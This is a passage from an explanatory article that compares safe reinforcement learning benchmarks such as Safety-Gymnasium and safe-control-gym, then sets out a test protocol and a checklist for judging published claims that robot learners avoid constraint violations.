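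Researchers still use these tasks. In 2026, Mani and colleagues reported lower cost rates with SHAPO on two of them, both with the simplest robot. They set the cost limit at 10 per episode instead of 25, so their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor to Safety Gym with more robots, camera images and tasks for several agents, and tests 16 algorithms on it. The main tables give return and cost relative to the limit, and a separate analysis covers how cost oscillates during training. PPO-Lagrangian kept within the limit on only 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, though this was more than any of the other seven safe algorithms for single agents. On six of those 14, its return was less than a tenth of ordinary PPO's. Every algorithm broke the limit on a task in which a racing car has to press buttons.

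The velocity tasks, in which a robot must run without going too fast, were easier. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on these tasks. This is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but three of the eight exceeded the limit on at least one. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it the most, with a cost 2.4 times the limit on the humanoid robot task.

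Safe-control-gym is for comparing reinforcement learning with conventional control. It simulates a pole on a cart and two simplified quadrotors, and it can add disturbances or change physical properties such as mass. Yuan and colleagues plot the share of time each method violates the constraint against the amount of training data, which shows how quickly the method becomes safe. A predictive controller that corrected its model with a Gaussian process needed far less data to become safe than PPO with a safety layer, but the controller started with an inaccurate model and the safety layer started with none. After training, the two violated the constraint about equally often.

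| Benchmark | Main scores | Are accidents during learning part of the score? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Total reward on the island task | No, although the task requires safety during learning |
| Safety Gym | Final return, final cost and cost rate | Yes |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Return and cost relative to the limit | Not in the main tables |
| safe-control-gym | Control error, time in violation and robustness | Partly, through violations at different amounts of training data |

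All four are simulations, and none of them shows whether a real machine would survive its training. Good results on one are also weak evidence of good results on another.

### A test protocol

Before the first run, the tester should write down what counts as a failure, how many runs there will be and what result would count as success. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to stop after a few lucky runs or to decide afterwards that a crash doesn't count as a failure.

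The most important baseline is the same learner without protection. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), a shield made hardly any difference to violations or returns in one set of grid worlds, because the pits were far from the best paths and the agents found safe routes on their own. Without an unshielded agent for comparison, the shield would have seemed to work. Two other useful baselines are random actions passed through the filter, which test it without help from a good policy, and a simple controller that does the task without learning.

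Each baseline should also get as much tuning as the new method. A new method can appear to beat an old one because the old one's code is worse. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of constrained policy optimization on the same navigation task, and their final costs were 1.1, 2.0 and 2.1 times the limit.

The next test is to make the model bounds wrong on purpose, which the Delft simulations did not do. The tester moves the true value progressively further outside the bounds and records when violations begin. The error needed to cause a violation can be small. If we ignore steering and the delay in changing pitch, the quadrotor with a 2.5 m warning range, flying at 1.0 m/s, needs the full 2.5 m to stop when its braking is 17% weaker than the lower bound.

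Sensor tests should include noise, delays, missing readings and readings that stay stuck at one value. If the quadrotor flies toward a wall at 1.2 m/s with a half-second sensor delay, it is 0.6 m closer to the wall than its sensor indicates. For SHERPA, the worst fault is a false all-clear, which can put fatal states in the known safe set. If 1% of readings near a wall are false all-clears and SHERPA takes a reading every half-second, it will get one about every 50 seconds it spends near a wall.

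A method that passes one such test may not pass the others. Yuan and colleagues found that an agent trained against disturbances to its control inputs coped well with noisy inputs but less well with a pole of a different length.

The tester should then fix all the settings and try the method in environments that were not used to choose them. These environments should differ in ways that affect safety, such as narrower corridors, thinner obstacles or a danger in a new position. Changing only the starting point makes the test too easy. If the designer adjusts the method after a failure, the next test needs new environments.

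Hardware tests come last. Few teams can demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on a real drone, because the 3,000 flights needed would take 250 hours at five minutes each. Real flights are more useful for checking the assumptions behind the simulation. With a step of half a second, one hour of flight allows 7,200 checks of whether the measured state falls inside the predicted set, although successive readings are not independent and so provide less evidence than 7,200 independent ones would. The first flights should be slow and take place behind a net or on a tether, so that a mistake does little damage.

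### Checklist for a published claim

Several of these questions come from a list that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest for identifying risks before an experiment.

- What counts as a failure, and does the definition include harm to people and property?
- Did the authors count violations during training as well as those of the final policy?
- Was the filter on or off when they tested the final policy?
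- How much did the agent explore or achieve, compared with an agent that does nothing?
- How did the same learner do without protection?
- How many independent training runs were there, and did the authors leave any out?
- If there were no failures, what is 3 divided by the number of runs?
- Did episodes stop at a maximum length, and how many reached it?
- Were the model bounds always correct in the tests?
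- What happened when sensors or controls were imprecise?
- Did the test environments differ from those used to choose the settings?
- Did the slowest decision finish before the next action was due?
- Did any of the learning take place on a real machine?
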